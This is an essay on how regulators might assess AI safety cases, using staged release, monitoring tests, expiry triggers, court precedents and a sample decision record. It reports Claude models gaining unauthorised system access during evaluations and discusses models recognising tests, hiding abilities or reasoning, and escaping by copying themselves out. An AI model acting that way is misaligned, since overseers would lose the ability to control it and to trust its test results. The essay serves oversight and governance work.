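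Monitoring is weaker against irreversible harm too. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's argument in its August 2026 risk report that a misaligned model would probably attempt reversible kinds of sabotage several times, so the company would catch at least one attempt. This is reasonable, since a monitor with an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if a model copies itself out of the company's control, the first attempt may be the only one that matters, and the monitor would have a 70% chance of missing it. Anthropic argued separately that it would probably contain such an escape before it caused catastrophic harm, but Zvi wasn't convinced.

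When the harm would be permanent and its probability is a guess, the official should prefer an option she can reverse while she finds out more. An exception can arise if delay would also do permanent harm, for instance because doctors would have used the model to diagnose patients during that time. The official should then include that harm when she compares her options, and the developer should support the claim with evidence as good as the regulator demands for everything else.

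### Conditions that produce evidence

Good conditions limit the damage if a judgement is wrong, and also produce data that tests the judgement. Staged release can do both. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. In a reply that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this, but that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available.

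A staged release depends on the developer controlling who can use the model. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic learned of the unauthorised access from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. A regulator that approves a staged release should therefore ask who has used the model as well as who has permission.

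Limits on use are easier to check when software enforces them. A contract that forbids customers from connecting the model to industrial equipment works only if they obey it. If the developer instead supplies a version that can't open network connections, the regulator can quickly test that it can't.

Monitoring systems need testing as a whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Even a component that works well is little use if nobody reads its alerts. The regulator could require the developer to plant fake incidents and count how many reach a person who can stop the model.

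An expiry date limits how long an approval can rest on outdated evidence. Anthropic's risk report published on 14 August covered its models as of 15 July, so it did not include Opus 5. To choose a date, the regulator can estimate how often new findings would have changed its decision. If there is a 10% chance of such a finding each month, the chance of at least one is 27% over three months and 47% over six. The approval should lapse unless the developer makes a new case, because letting it continue until the regulator objects would shift the burden of proof to the regulator.

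The approval should name the findings that would void it immediately, even before its expiry date. The developer's own list of limitations is a good source of these. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, might recognise tests more often, and might change suddenly with scale. To address the last of these, a regulator could end approval if the developer wants to rely on the same case for a successor model that does twice as well on tests of hidden reasoning.

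The regulator has to control the wording of these triggers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. Zvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would only write lax ones, but he wants a much higher bar for loosening them when a model is about to reach a threshold.

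A developer may also want to waive a trigger because the overall risk still seems low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because people set early warning thresholds so that they can act while the risk is still low.

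### What weeks of public use add

Some evidence arrives only after release. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026), but thought several sub-claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's alignment tests, which might have been less sensitive because the model could tell when it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

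METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new show of ability. A regulator deciding before release would have had the same weak sub-claims without that evidence from public use, so it couldn't have relied on METR's conclusion.

A small release is safer than a public one but provides less evidence, unless the developer monitors it much more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that six weeks of public use would have a 40% chance of exposing the tendency if it exists. Six weeks without an incident would then lower the reviewers' estimate to about 6%. If the developer instead gave the model to a few hundred people, who had only a 10% chance of exposing the tendency, a clean record would lower the estimate only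 to about 9%. If staff read every transcript from that small release and this raised the detection rate to 60%, a clean record would lower the estimate to about 4%.

It also matters who searched for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, although it did. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

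That incident happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But METR was judging how the model might misbehave, and Anthropic's own files contained a relevant example that nobody had yet found. A report of "no major incidents" nearly always means only that nobody has noticed one.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, with no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The result therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the search catches about half of such incidents or more, provided that nobody designed it with those four in mind.

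### A risk rating that went up

That August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the risk report, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

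This seems right, since doubt about an argument for a very low risk should raise the estimate. Zvi, who thought several of the supporting arguments were weak, also agreed with rating the risk no lower than "low". People inside Anthropic disagreed about the change, with senior staff on both sides, according to a review of the draft that the company had one of its models write. A regulator would want to know what its opponents argued.

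According to the LessWrong outline, Anthropic published the revised rating before reviewing the transcripts of an incident in AISI's testing of Mythos 5. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying records.

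In the same report, Anthropic raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering that its filters hadn't run on its human feedback platforms. The new rating corrected its estimate of the risk at the time. A regulator that had relied on the February rating would have needed a condition that required Anthropic to report such corrections and reopened the approval when it did.

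### Reasons that would survive in court

The regulator's decision is also a judgement that goes beyond the data, so it should meet the standard that the regulator applies to developers. The official making the decision has to write down the evidence she relied on, the steps from that evidence to her decision, the alternatives she rejected and why, the objections of anyone who disagreed, and what would change her mind. Courts already ask government agencies for much of this.

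In 1981 the US road-safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit most cars with automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency said it could no longer predict that the rule would save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. The agency also hadn't properly considered that automatic belts, unlike ordinary ones, protect people who do nothing. The court accepted that agencies must often use judgement when the data don't settle a question, but held that merely invoking "substantial uncertainty" doesn't justify a decision. It also refused to accept reasons that lawyers supplied after the decision.

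State Farm was about an agency that had removed a protection, so an AI regulator shouldn't assume that only refusals need reasons. If it approves a broad release, it should explain why a limited one wouldn't have been better.

In the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia. The federal workplace-safety agency had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, relying heavily on the assumption that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe. No single opinion had a majority, but the leading one required the agency to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The agency didn't need precise figures, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

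A regulator that cites Benzene has to notice that the agency carried the burden of proof because it was imposing a rule under a statute that the court read as requiring a finding of significant risk. An official who refuses approval under a safety-case regime has no such burden, but she might need to show a significant risk before ordering every developer to install a particular safeguard.

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) gives regulators more discretion. The Federal Communications Commission had loosened its limits on owning several local media outlets, and critics objected that it had poor data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision because the commission had asked for evidence, acknowledged the gaps in what it received, and made a reasonable prediction. The law didn't generally require agencies to do their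 own studies. That is a low standard for catastrophic risk, though. A regulator that approves a model because it asked for evidence of danger and received little is arguing from ignorance, even if a court would uphold the approval.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the withdrawal of authorisation for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU had acted because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although its own scientific committee hadn't thought the evidence showed an immediate risk to public health. The court held that the EU could act before the risk was proven, but not on conjecture alone, and only after a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. The EU could depart from its committee's opinion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. An official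 judging an AI developer's safety case could overrule her reviewers on the same terms, whether they had recommended accepting the case or refusing it.

Judges in such cases mostly check how an agency reasoned, not whether its prediction came true, so an official can write reasons that satisfy a court and still approve a dangerous model.

### Checking that the decision-maker understands the case

She can also sign a safety case that gives good reasons she doesn't understand. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. They worry this is no longer true, because developers work under more time pressure and can use AI to produce documents that seem coherent without anyone understanding them.

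They propose that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision she is accountable for, and why she framed it that way. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

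In the power-grid example, a colleague could test whether the regulator can predict by asking how the risk would change if the monitor stopped working for a week. He could test whether she can revise her view by telling her that the model had seen the hacking exercises in training and asking what she would now decide. If she has framed the choice as releasing now or waiting a month, he could ask why she left out limited access.

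Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all 20 combinations, using their invented robotics firm. Nobody has taken the tests, so we don't know whether they are practical or whether officials who pass make better decisions. A confident speaker might do well without understanding much, while technical details might trip up a good official who rightly leaves them to an engineer. A regulator could find out by testing officials on old safety cases in which someone later discovered a serious fault, and checking whether high scorers were more likely to spot it. Until then, the most useful part is probably the list of things an official doesn't understand, because it takes an hour to write and shows her whom she is relying on.

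### A model record of a decision

This record uses the power-grid example, with invented details. The developer has asked for a broad release.

| Entry | What the official writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | I need more evidence before approving a broad release. I approve access for 40 vetted researchers, with the conditions below. |
| Standard | For broad release, a yearly risk of a major blackout below 1 in 5,000. For research access, stated reasoning, some indirect evidence and working monitoring. I fixed both on 4 January and opened the case on 11 January. |
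| Evidence | The model failed hacking exercises that human apprentices pass, and security experts got no useful help from it. There is no trial on a replica control system, because a conclusive one would take five months. |
| Judgement | The model probably tried its best, since its written reasoning shows no sign of holding back. My reviewers think the argument is 80% to 95% likely to be sound, and put the risk from broad release between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500. |
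| Best objection | A model that hides its abilities might also hide its reasoning. The developer hasn't answered this. |
| Evidence requested | Train a copy of the model with rewards for solving the exercises. If its score rises by no more than 5 percentage points, the case for broad release will meet the standard. |
| Alternatives rejected | Refusing outright, because the experiment takes only six weeks. Broad release with monitoring, because an attacker could finish before anyone read the alert. |
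| Conditions | The model runs on the developer's servers without a network connection. The developer logs every session, plants 100 fake attacks a month and sends us the results within a week. It has shown us that it can cut off all access within an hour. |
| Expiry | Three months from today. Any renewal needs a new case. |
| Findings that void the approval | The trained copy's score rises by more than 5 points. The monitor misses more than 10 fake attacks in a month. Anyone else uses the model. The developer changes the model or its tools. |
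| Dissent | One reviewer would refuse research access too, because some of the researchers work for power companies. I accept that risk because we interviewed them all and will read their sessions ourselves. |
| What I don't understand | How the monitor decides what to flag. I am relying on our engineer, who tested it with fake attacks of her own. |
| Responsibility | My name, signature and the date, with the reviewers' full report attached. |
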